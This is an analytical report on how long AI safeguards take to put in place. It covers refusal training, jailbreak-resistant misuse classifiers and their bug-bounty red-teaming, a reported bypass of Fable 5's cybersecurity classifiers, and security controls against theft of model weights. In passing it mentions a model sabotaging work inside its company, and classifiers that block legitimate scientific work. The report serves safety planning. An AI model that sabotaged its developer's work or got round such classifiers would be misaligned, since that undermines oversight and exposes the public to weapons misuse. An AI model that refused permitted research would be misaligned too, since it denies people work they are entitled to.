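# How long different classes of AI safeguards take to put in place

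## How the preparation time of a safeguard is counted

An AI safeguard is any measure that reduces the harm a capable AI model could do. Companies, governments and the rest of society all build them. A company can train its model to refuse dangerous requests. The European Union can pass a law and back it with harmonised standards, technical standards that give companies a recognised way to show compliance. Firms that sell synthetic DNA can check their customers and what they order, and anyone who runs a computer network can patch its software or move it to post-quantum cryptography (encryption and signature methods designed to resist quantum computers).

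The lead time of a safeguard is the time from the decision to build it until it works as intended. Some safeguards take weeks, while others take years because they require construction, recruitment, negotiation or legislation. AI models gain abilities quickly and on no fixed schedule, so a safeguard with a long lead time may not be ready until after the danger appears. The exposure gap is the time during which a dangerous capability exists without the safeguard meant for it.

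Dates for AI safeguards are fairly easy to find but hard to compare. The people who publish them count preparation time between different starting and ending events, and they often give planned dates where a reader expects actual ones.

### Model weights and security levels

The core of an AI model is its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model cheaply and without its provider's restrictions. The policy research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent for a finished model to process 1,000 tokens (word fragments).

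The wrong person can gain access to a dangerous capability by asking for help through the ordinary product or by stealing the model's weights. Companies try to prevent the first with refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and with misuse classifiers, separate models that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Users sometimes get past these defences with carefully built prompts, known as jailbreaks. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from an American think tank, points out that anyone who holds the weights can undo refusal training, so even a jailbreak-proof model is safe only if the servers that store it are secure. Securing the servers doesn't help with an open-weight model, because anyone may download its weights.

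RAND ranks the protection of weights by the attacker it should stop:

- SL1 can likely stop amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and people who attack thousands of targets at random.
- SL2 can likely stop most professional hackers who attack opportunistically, with moderate effort or no particular target.
- SL3 can likely stop criminal hacking syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
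- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, the kind they can mount more than 100 times a year.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it. The wording weakens at the top, from "likely" to "plausibly", and in 2024 RAND thought no one could achieve SL5. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the levels to the know-how behind AI models.

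### If-then commitments

A model that can do little harm does not need SL4. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. An if-then commitment is a promise to put a named safeguard in place if a model reaches a named threshold.

The Carnegie Endowment's primer works through one example of an if-then commitment. It applies if a model's advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance, say above 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably defeat a determined user who wants such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to get the weights. A developer who can't do both should neither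 release the model nor keep it.

People who disagree about the pace of AI can sign the same promise, which is part of its appeal. Those who think the capability is decades away expect to pay for little more than some testing. Painter (2025) also makes this argument in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, and describes seeing companies hire more security and safety staff once their leaders realised that unfinished safeguards could delay the next model. Painter is policy director at METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities and advises companies on these promises.

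Most large AI developers now put such promises in published safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them. Nine define capability thresholds, eleven cover the security of model weights, and all twelve cover safeguards on models in use. Nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. OpenAI's policy requires adequate safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, and during development for one with "Critical" capability, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

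The effect of a late safeguard depends on those halting clauses. If a company really will stop, it loses time and money while it waits for the safeguard. If it won't, the safeguard has to be ready when the model crosses the threshold. A template from METR calls for robust mitigations to be in place before the hazardous capabilities develop. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explicitly state Google DeepMind's assumption that developers can prepare mitigations on timescales derived from forecasts of when a model will reach the threshold. This works only if the forecast is roughly right and extends further ahead than the safeguard's lead time.

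Shah and colleagues call this difficulty an evidence dilemma, because preparation has to begin before there is clear evidence of the capability. They also think powerful AI might arrive by 2030, so they favour mitigations that developers can add quickly to existing training methods. That seems sensible for software, but it doesn't help with safeguards such as a secure building or a law.

Slow safeguards can also weaken developers' promises to halt. Painter thought it quite likely that developers would feel pressure to cross their own thresholds because a competitor had, and attributed part of that pressure to security measures that aren't ready. The AI company Anthropic has since loosened its own commitment somewhat. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, the company's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate mitigations in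 place before its models reached the next level. In the February 2026 announcement of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic reported that ASL-3, a set of deployment and security protections first activated in May 2025, had proved feasible, but that it might be unable to build the safeguards for higher levels alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) therefore separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer commits unconditionally to the industry list. It still promises to delay its models when it has a clear lead over competitors. METR's count of eight development-halting policies includes the older Anthropic text, so it probably overstates how firm these clauses are today.

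### Stages of lead time

The first stage of lead time is the decision, when someone with authority commits people and money. Research follows if nobody yet knows how to build the safeguard. The next stages are design and building or buying, and often hiring, which can be the slow part. Anthropic has said, in a passage the Carnegie Endowment quotes, that several of its teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of reaching ASL-3 in time. Staffing is harder for small firms. One person told Painter that strong security might require a company of 30 to stop its research and put everyone on the problem. Testing usually means red-teaming, in which people attack the safeguard to see whether it holds. Operation begins when the safeguard covers the real system, and work continues after that because attackers adapt.

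Adding up the stages usually overstates the preparation time, because they overlap. RAND generally advises organisations to finish one security level before investing in the next, but it makes an exception for those that need several levels within a few years. They may have to start the slow measures from the higher levels alongside the easy ones. These slow measures are long-lead parts, which organisations must order, build or recruit long before the rest.

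Activation time is the time needed to switch a safeguard on once its long-lead parts exist. It can be very short even when the lead time was long, so mistaking it for the lead time makes the safeguard seem faster to put in place than it is.

Warning time is the period between the first credible evidence that a dangerous capability is coming and the capability's arrival. If a developer waits for that evidence before starting work on a safeguard, there will be an exposure gap unless the safeguard's lead time is shorter than the warning time.

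Developers can try to lengthen the warning time by acting when tests show that a model is near the threshold but has not clearly crossed it. This margin, which the Carnegie Endowment calls a buffer, has been hard to measure. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for tests that would leave room for a sixfold increase in scale, but in October 2024 the company admitted that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. By February 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. These results ruled out a strong claim that risk was low but were not enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. According to Anthropic, more powerful models are available before such studies finish, so the warning time can shrink to nothing.

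In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), a public list of safety goals, Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. The company aims to broadly harden its internal systems, including against theft of model weights, by July 1, 2027. If both dates held, the capability would arrive some months before the hardening was complete. However, early 2027 is only the earliest date Anthropic finds plausible, and the company expects to have met most of its goals by the time the capability arrives.

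### Starting and stopping the clock

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the company's roadmap, covers a finished goal whose dates are unusually well recorded. The goal was to find jailbreaks in the company's classifiers against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic already ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the jailbreaks they find, and wanted an internal method at least as good as all the participants together. It built an automated system and tested it on the same 8 questions and 3 generations of biological-weapons classifiers as the human participants. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations of question and classifier.

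How long did that take? It depends on the events.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic sets the goal, February 19, 2026 | Target date, January 1, 2027 | 316 |
| Anthropic sets the goal, February 19, 2026 | Anthropic announces success, October 19, 2026 | 242 |
| Anthropic sets the goal, February 19, 2026 | Anthropic completes the goal, October 6, 2026 | 229 |
| Comparison bounties begin, April 20, 2026 | Anthropic completes the goal, October 6, 2026 | 169 |

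The best figure for the preparation time is 229 days, and even that is probably too short. Anthropic already had a technical path in mind when it set the goal, so some of the thinking came earlier. The finished system needs 24 to 48 hours to do its job, compared with weeks to months for a bounty, but this is much closer to an activation time than a preparation time.

Lead time should be counted from the decision to build the safeguard. If that date has not been published, the date of the first public commitment can be used instead, but the result is then a minimum. The count should end when the safeguard works on the systems it is meant for, ideally after someone has tried and failed to defeat it. If only the switch-on date is public, it can be used with a note that it shows the safeguard was running, but not how well it worked. If a safeguard is introduced in parts, each part needs its own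 date.

Announcing a safeguard does not end its preparation time. In October 2024 Anthropic published a detailed description of its ASL-3 safeguards, seven months before it activated them. Many of the security measures were already in place, but Anthropic's teams were still building the user-facing safeguards against misuse.

A report that a goal was completed does not always mean that a safeguard is in place. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of launching ambitious security research projects by April 1. It reported success on April 2 because it had chosen two projects and begun work, but any safeguard that might come out of them was still close to the beginning of its preparation. One of the two was a small-scale trial of working under extreme security. Anthropic later reported that it had broadly achieved the substance of that project, though it had given little attention to the physical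 security controls in the original description.

### Measured intervals, targets and guesses

A measured interval, like the 229 days above, runs between two dated events that have already happened. A planner's target has a real start but only an intended end. The planner usually knows the work well but also sets the priorities, which change. Two of Anthropic's targets turned out to be poor predictions. It finished the jailbreak-finding system 87 days early, and it postponed the first phase of the extreme-security trial from May 15 to September 30, 2026, to free resources for more urgent hardening. Anthropic describes its roadmap goals as public aims that it will grade itself on, and says they "are not hard commitments".

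An expert's guess may not be based on any actual project. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts the research and development for SL5 at five years. Nobody had reached SL5 when RAND described it, so there was no finished case to check this estimate against, though it may still be the best available.

Only finished safeguards have measured lead times, and among recent projects the quick ones finish first. Lead times for the slow ones are mostly targets or guesses, so the evidence is weakest for the safeguards that would have to start earliest.

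## Refusal training and misuse classifiers

Refusal training and misuse classifiers are among the fastest safeguards to put in place, and their lead times are unusually well documented. The time depends mostly on how much of the safeguard already exists. Anthropic can retrain an existing classifier within hours. Extending its classifiers to cover hacking as well took about two months. Inventing the method behind them took at least seven months and perhaps twenty.

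### Refusal training

After its main training on text, a language model has no built-in limits on what it will answer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes two common ways to add them. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of requests with good replies, including refusals, and train the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, people or other AI systems compare the model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. Developers usually combine the two. They already do this for every major model, so adding a forbidden subject probably takes little extra time.

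Refusal training alone is weak protection against people who try to get round it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran thousands of jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons on a Claude model with only refusal training, and 86 percent succeeded. The researchers had already discarded attacks that failed on an unrestricted model, which made the test harder, but a determined attacker would discard them too. Training a model to refuse more also makes it start turning down legitimate medical questions.

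### How developers build a misuse classifier

Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, named their classifiers after a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and what to block. One classifier reads the user's request and another reads the answer as the model writes it. Building the pair takes six steps:

1. **Define the forbidden content.** For its 2025 release Anthropic sorted uses into prohibited, clearly permissible, and permissible but close to the danger. The permitted categories need as much care as the forbidden ones, since a classifier without them blocks too much.
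2. **Generate examples.** A model without refusal training writes requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers. Software adds reworded and translated versions, and a language model composes simulated attacks.
3. **Train.** Developers fine-tune language models on these examples. After each token, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the score passes a threshold.
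4. **Measure false refusals.** The team tries many thresholds and keeps the one that stops the most attacks without exceeding a set limit on harmless requests blocked.
5. **Attack it.** Outside testers try to defeat the whole system, usually for money.
6. **Release it.** The company watches live traffic for missed attacks and false alarms, and exempts customers it has vetted.

The computing needed to update a classifier is quick. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), making a new version of an existing classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes another one to two hours, though putting it into the product can take days. Steps that need human judgement are much slower. When Anthropic rewrote the biology rules for one of its models in 2026, the work took several weeks, including expert feedback, new training data, retraining and checks.

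A developer who needs a safeguard quickly can skip training a classifier and instruct an existing language model to judge each exchange, which could serve as a stopgap. Sharma and colleagues tried three versions of this. All three stopped fewer attacks than the trained classifiers, refused more ordinary traffic and cost more to run.

### From the 2024 plan to Claude Opus 4

Anthropic published its ASL-3 plan on October 15, 2024. The deployment half had four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring of finished answers, and a procedure for responding to new jailbreaks. The research paper followed in January 2025, and Anthropic switched the system on for Claude Opus 4 in May.

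Inventing the method and putting it to use therefore took at least seven months. Counting from the company's first scaling policy, which took effect on September 19, 2023, gives about 20 months. Work probably began between these two starting points, since a team that describes its design in October must have started earlier.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided to use the new safeguards on its next top model after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The safeguards were working at most about three months after that decision. This interval covers only activation and excludes the research, which was already done.

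Anthropic also started before it had to. It could no longer rule out that Opus 4 crossed the capability threshold, though it had not established that it did, and it wanted to begin finding faults in its safeguards early. The first classifiers covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic was still considering whether to add other weapons.

### What the tests found

Anthropic's main concern was the universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. A person trying to build a weapon needs help with many steps, so a method that works on only one question helps them much less.

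For the first large test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. Participants tried to get the model to answer ten questions about weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail an unrestricted model gave. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task (the central estimate is 4,720) and filed 113 reports. None of the reports answered all ten questions. One appeared to, but only because a software error let the model keep writing briefly after the classifier had flagged the answer.

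The prototype was also unusable, because it refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. The researchers expanded the list of harmless content, reset the thresholds and switched to smaller classifier models. They then wrote new rules for chemical weapons. This is the earliest published case of adapting the method to a different danger, but they give no dates for it. The improved version blocked over 95 percent of the jailbreak attempts that had mostly defeated refusal training. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7 percent more computation. These tests were automated, and no human attackers had yet tried to break the improved version.

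In a later public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question and four answered all eight. According to Anthropic, each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. The answers they got were usually less detailed than an unrestricted model's, perhaps because the four moved on as soon as an answer passed.

Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic tested its new classifiers on about 10,000 attacks that applied known jailbreaks to 25 biology questions. The classifiers blocked 99.7 percent of them. They also blocked 98.3 percent of the attacks that had produced useful answers in earlier bounty testing, compared with 93.1 percent for the prototype. Known attacks are easier to block than new ones, however, and bounty hunters and other testers still found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks. Anthropic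 said it had fixes for these.

### The 2026 successors

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found weaknesses in the older design that came from judging requests and answers separately. They replaced it with an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the request that produced it. This was more robust but took 50 percent more compute to run, so they looked for ways to reduce the compute. In the final system, a linear probe, a very small classifier that uses the model's internal calculations, checks all traffic and passes about 5.5 percent of it to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the larger classifier.

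The table gives the results for four systems. A serious weakness is an attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model gives.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
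| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and convincing, but the evidence on robustness is weaker than it looks. The testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate they would have found three or four, so the difference could partly be luck. They also spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. The bounty hunters had likewise failed to find one that gave fully detailed answers on the third system, but expert testers outside the bounty later found one, with automated tools and a lot of effort.

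The final system ran on live traffic for a month starting December 1, 2025, about eleven months after the first paper. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that an entirely new defence would take weeks to months. The record suggests that a redesign of this size falls at the upper end of that range.

### Updating an existing classifier

The fastest repairs use a language model to write many variations of a newly reported jailbreak, which then become training data. Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks, split in half by date. Training on variations of the earlier half cut the success rate of the later half from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. It also raised the false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 percent, so a quick patch can make the product worse for legitimate users.

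Anthropic expected to make most such repairs in 1 to 10 days. That figure is a planning estimate, whereas the hours of computing mentioned earlier come from an experiment. The best-measured case, the repair of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, took longer, partly for reasons that had little to do with the classifier.

### OpenAI's biology safeguards

OpenAI warned on June 18, 2025 that it expected its upcoming models to reach "High" capability in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice with basic training create a biological or chemical threat. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) lists the safeguards the company had ready. It trained its models to refuse openly harmful requests and to answer ambiguous ones in general terms, without step-by-step laboratory instructions. Automated monitors blocked suspicious answers and passed cases to further automated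 review and, when needed, to people, who could suspend accounts. As Cunningham and colleagues describe it, a fast classifier first checks whether an exchange concerns biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines only the exchanges that do.

Counting from the warning would understate how long OpenAI's safeguards took, because the company had already deployed first versions of the whole system on several models, including o3, that were still below the High level. It used this period to improve the monitors and fix problems in its human review. Anthropic did much the same with Opus 4. The approach seems sensible, because running a safeguard early on a less dangerous model lets developers fix its initial problems before they matter.

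Anthropic has published far more than OpenAI about its tests, so outsiders can judge how well its classifiers worked at a given date. OpenAI describes the human reviewers more fully. A company has to recruit and train these reviewers, and it can't retrain them in minutes.

### From Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The company gave it only to selected organisations that defend important software, because of the large jump in capabilities described in the model's technical report. In the announcement, quoted at the time by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic made wider release depend on new safeguards, chiefly against hacking, and planned to try them first on a less dangerous Opus model. On June 9, 63 days after the announcement, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

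Fable 5 came with classifiers for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers). When a classifier is triggered, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic says this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions in early data. Participants in an outside bug bounty on the cybersecurity classifiers found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief first attempt.

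The safeguards were probably the main constraint during the 63 days. Anthropic had named them as the condition for release, and in the month before launch it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on them. But Anthropic also had to finish a new model, since Fable 5 runs on a newer one than Mythos Preview, at less than half the price. Some of the safeguard work also came before April, because the new classifiers extended ones the company had been running for some time. The 63 days are therefore a fair measure of how long the public waited, but only a rough guide to how long it takes to adapt a classifier to a new danger.

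The last week of the interval is the most puzzling. On June 2, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that general release would need highly robust safeguards that it had "yet to develop". It released the model seven days later. The same post may explain this. It describes the difficulty as making safeguards both strong and precise, and the Fable 5 classifiers were strong but not precise. An Anthropic representative told Axios that the launch settings were deliberately conservative and would catch some legitimate scientific and security work (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). In biology and chemistry, the classifiers sent most requests to the weaker model.

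Making the classifier more precise took longer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), dated August 7, describes the rewritten rules mentioned above, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent. The classifier was still blocking professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design at that point, 59 days after launch. Anthropic estimated that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so it released the model sooner and left biologists to wait for fuller access.

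The US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and on June 12, three days after the model's launch, it restricted exports. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone. It then trained a better classifier, which blocked the reported method in over 99 percent of cases, and users regained access on July 1, 19 days after the restriction. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also reports that the new classifier raises more false alarms in routine programming work.

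The whole process, including the repair, took 19 days, about twice the upper end of the 1 to 10 days planned in 2025. Training the classifier was probably a small part of this. Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, and the return date depended on officials lifting the order. Anthropic said the bypass was minor and that weaker models could find the same software flaws. Government involvement can add weeks to a classifier's return to service, even if retraining it takes only hours.

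### Whether a classifier built in weeks is good enough

These short intervals end at release, but a classifier can be running within weeks and still fail against a serious attacker, in which case the lead time should extend past release. An OpenAI official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) thought that biology safeguards needed to be nearly perfect. No classifier described here is near that standard. Testers eventually broke several of them, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

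The length of the tests isn't conclusive either. A thousand hours is about half a working year for one person, but a group of ten could work that many hours in under three weeks. Criminals who expect to make money from hacking have good reason to spend that time.

Anthropic argues that a safeguard can work without being perfect, provided that jailbreaks are hard to find and short-lived. The company expected a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak for its 2025 system to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much help an attacker needs. Anthropic assumed that a novice building a biological weapon would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that lasted a day would not be enough. It conceded that its protection is weaker if a little guidance is enough. The assumption seems reasonable for biological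 weapons but may fit hacking less well, since one working attack on the right software can do a lot of damage.

A classifier built in a hurry can make up for some of the haste by also blocking a wide band of requests that are probably harmless. This leaves a margin, so an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only low-risk material. Anthropic took this approach with Fable 5, which explains why the hurry showed up mostly as false refusals. It is less clear how well the approach holds against a universal jailbreak, which would cross the whole margin at once, and the UK testers' early progress is a reason for caution. A broad classifier after two months of work looks like real protection against most people, but weaker protection against skilled attackers with time to spend.

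### Filtering the training data

Classifiers run on the provider's servers, so they offer no protection once someone has downloaded or stolen the weights. Refusal training is built into the weights, but the Frontier Model Forum cites research in which further training on as few as several dozen harmful examples undid it.

Developers of open-weight models therefore have more reason to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. They can filter the training data, using keyword lists or classifiers to find and remove documents about weapons or detailed attack methods. The filter may be quick to build, but it has no effect until the developer has trained a model on the filtered data, so the lead time includes the whole training run. A developer who discovers a dangerous ability afterwards can't apply a new filter without training again.

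The alternative is unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. It would be faster, but the Forum warns that a modest amount of further training may restore that knowledge.

Filtering training data also has limits. The same papers on pathogens can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon, so a strict filter makes the model worse at legitimate science. A model may still work out dangerous information by combining harmless facts. A user can also restore the missing knowledge by training the model further or including the documents in a request. Someone who already has the right documents needs less help, so filtering should be most useful against novices.

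A company with a closed model can launch with broad classifiers and narrow them two months later, as Anthropic did. The developer of an open-weight model has to choose which data to filter out before training, when it can only forecast what the model will be able to do, and it can't recall the released weights if the forecast is wrong.

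## Company security against criminals: Anthropic's ASL-3 programme

Besides its classifiers, the ASL-3 programme included security controls meant to stop thieves from copying the model weights. Anthropic activated ASL-3 on May 22, 2025, 611 days (about 20 months) after it released its first scaling policy on September 19, 2023. That interval is a useful guide to how long a company needs to build protection against criminals, but Anthropic changed the standard during that time and has published little evidence of how well the finished controls work.

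### From the first policy to activation

Anthropic's earlier security standard, ASL-2, was supposed to stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 had to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic says the standard covers political hackers, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and some insiders. It also covers state-sponsored groups that attack many targets at once, but not those that single out Anthropic. The company also excluded about ten non-state groups that have the resources of a state and can break in through software flaws nobody else knows about.

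The 611 days are probably a minimum, because some of the ideas predated the policy. Anthropic had discussed two-party authorization, one of the main controls, in a July 2023 post.

Anthropic rewrote the policy on October 15, 2024, 392 days after the first version. The new version replaced detailed security requirements with a more general description of what the security had to achieve. Anthropic also published a non-binding plan for achieving it, which listed 17 groups of controls. Most are ordinary practice at careful companies, such as prompt software updates, laptops from vetted manufacturers and central storage of security logs. A few are more unusual, such as planting fake model weights as bait for intruders and sweeping the company's offices for listening devices.

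Anthropic activated its ASL-3 programme 219 days after the plan. Many of the controls were already running by October 2024, so Anthropic spent those seven months finishing the programme, and that period would be a poor estimate of how long a company starting from nothing would take.

The programme also involved hiring. Anthropic expected ASL-3 to require roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or closely related jobs. The share at activation was 5.2 percent, just above the bottom of that range. A growing company has to keep recruiting security staff to hold that percentage steady.

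### Two-party authorization and approved software

By the time it activated its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic had added more than 100 security controls. They covered six routes an attacker might take: employees' devices, outside suppliers, offices, cloud systems, the use of limited access to gain more, and the removal of data.

Under two-party authorization, no employee can reach the model weights alone. Someone who needs access has to authenticate with a physical security key and give a reason, and a second person has to approve the request at the time. A criminal who steals one employee's password doesn't get the weights, and a dishonest employee has to deceive or recruit a colleague. Access also expires automatically, so fewer people have it at any moment and unusual behaviour is easier to notice.

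Employees' computers run only software on an approved list, a method called binary allowlisting. The list blocks everything the company hasn't cleared, including new malware that ordinary antivirus programs miss because they look for known malware. It also blocks harmless programs that someone may need. Anthropic claims only that the list, together with monitoring software on the same devices, blocks less sophisticated malware.

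The company also tightened the rules for changing sensitive code. Some changes need extra reviewers, and programmers have to sign their work cryptographically so that an intruder can't submit a change under someone else's name. Claude helps review routine changes so that the new rules don't slow programmers down too much.

These controls have long been available to any company willing to put up with the inconvenience. Anthropic could therefore copy established methods, which probably saved it time.

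### Limits on outgoing data

The least conventional control, which Anthropic calls an egress bandwidth control, limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. It works because the weights are very large files.

A model with 500 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, would take up one terabyte. (These numbers are only an illustration, as Anthropic has published neither the size of its models nor its bandwidth limits.) A thief could copy the file in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, but would need about 93 days at one megabit per second. The limit only has to slow the copying enough for the security team to notice the unusual traffic and cut it off, even if the attacker has already got past the other defences.

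The same limit barely protects small files. A one-megabyte document describing how to train the model would take eight seconds to send out. The limit also has to allow legitimate traffic, including the model's answers to customers, and an attacker could try to hide stolen data in that traffic or carry it out on a disk.

Before a company can set a low limit on outbound data, it has to find out what data normally leaves its systems and why. Anthropic found that this mapping also improved its ability to detect and respond to intruders. It described the limits in place when it activated ASL-3 as preliminary, and expected to reach rates "over time" at which stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult. The control designed specifically for weights was therefore still unfinished at activation.

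The October 2024 plan doesn't mention limits on outgoing data. Anthropic may have left them out to keep them secret, or it may have added them later, in which case it went from the idea to a first working version in under 219 days.

Anthropic published results from thousands of hours of attacks on its classifiers, including a count of the failures, but there are no comparable numbers for its security controls. Outside auditors reviewed an early design and suggested improvements, and the company staged simulated attacks on itself, but it hasn't published the results. Its list of remaining work included reducing the number of exceptions to its own controls. Secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of weaknesses would help thieves. But outsiders know only that Anthropic judged the standard met on May 22, 2025, and can't tell whether the controls would have stopped a competent criminal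 group that day.

### The change of scope eight days before activation

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote on which insiders its ASL-3 security standard excludes. The earlier text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excludes all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders.

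The term "sophisticated insider" is misleading, because it is defined by access rather than skill. It means anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. ASL-3 covers only "basic" insiders, who have neither, so it leaves out the employees best placed to steal the weights. RAND's SL3 does cover disgruntled employees, so ASL-3 falls short of it on this point.

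Anthropic meant ASL-3 to address the danger of large numbers of people with basic technical training getting unrestricted help with weapons. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft of a model, and that the relatively small number of employees capable of theft didn't change the risk much. ASL-3 security also applied to models that could automate the work of a junior AI researcher. With these, Anthropic worried mainly that a model would sabotage work inside the company, which it could do without being stolen.

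In *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, Greenblatt (2025), an AI safety researcher, welcomed the new protections the day after activation but accused Anthropic of quietly lowering its security standard at the last minute so that it could meet its own requirements. On his reading, the company wasn't ready to meet the old standard and changed it to avoid delaying the model.

The public record isn't enough to establish Anthropic's motive. The company disclosed the change in its changelog but described it as minor. Its argument that few people could steal the weights is weak in one respect, because a single employee who stole them and posted them online would give everyone unrestricted access. Anthropic warned in its activation report that stolen weights would allow the prolonged, unmonitored use it feared. The argument is stronger if it is only about the likelihood of theft, because few employees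 would want to steal the weights and two-party authorization makes it harder for those who do.

Whatever the motive for the change, the 611 days measure how long Anthropic took to meet the narrower standard. Nobody outside the company knows when, or whether, it met the earlier one.

Critics also objected that Anthropic activated ASL-3 without publicly defining ASL-4. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the online publication Obsolete, points out that the 2023 policy promised to define ASL-4 by the time the company reached ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work. That may be a fair answer about the policy's wording, but a company still can't start the slow parts of a safeguard, such as ordering equipment or recruiting staff, until it has decided what the safeguard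 is.

### Targets and outcomes in the 2026 roadmap

Anthropic (2026) keeps a log with its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. The log lists 12 updates up to October 19, 2026, including postponements and a corrected typo in a deadline, so readers can compare the company's targets with what happened.

| Area | Goal | Date set (2026) | Target | Status on October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Start one to three ambitious research projects | February 19 | April 1, 2026 | Done by April 2, so on time or a day late |
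| Security | First phase of an extreme-security trial | April 2 | May 15, 2026, later September 30 | Revised; broadly done September 30, 138 days after the first target |
| Security | Prototype that traces answers to a particular set of weights | April 2 | September 30, 2026 | Done September 30, on time |
| Security | Harden internal systems broadly | By May 5 | July 1, 2027 | Open, with two areas added |
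| Safeguards | Report on how long to keep customer data | February 19 | April 1, 2026 | Done March 29, 3 days early |
| Safeguards | Internal method for finding jailbreaks | February 19 | January 1, 2027 | Done October 6, 87 days early |
| Safeguards | Automated investigation of attacks | By May 5 | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Security, safeguards and alignment | Record and analyse all critical AI development | By May 5 | January 1, 2027 | Open |
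| Alignment | Check models and training against Claude's constitution | February 19, wording revised July 10 | October 1, 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
| Policy | Proposals for policymakers | February 19 | July 1, 2026 | Reported done July 8, a week after the target |
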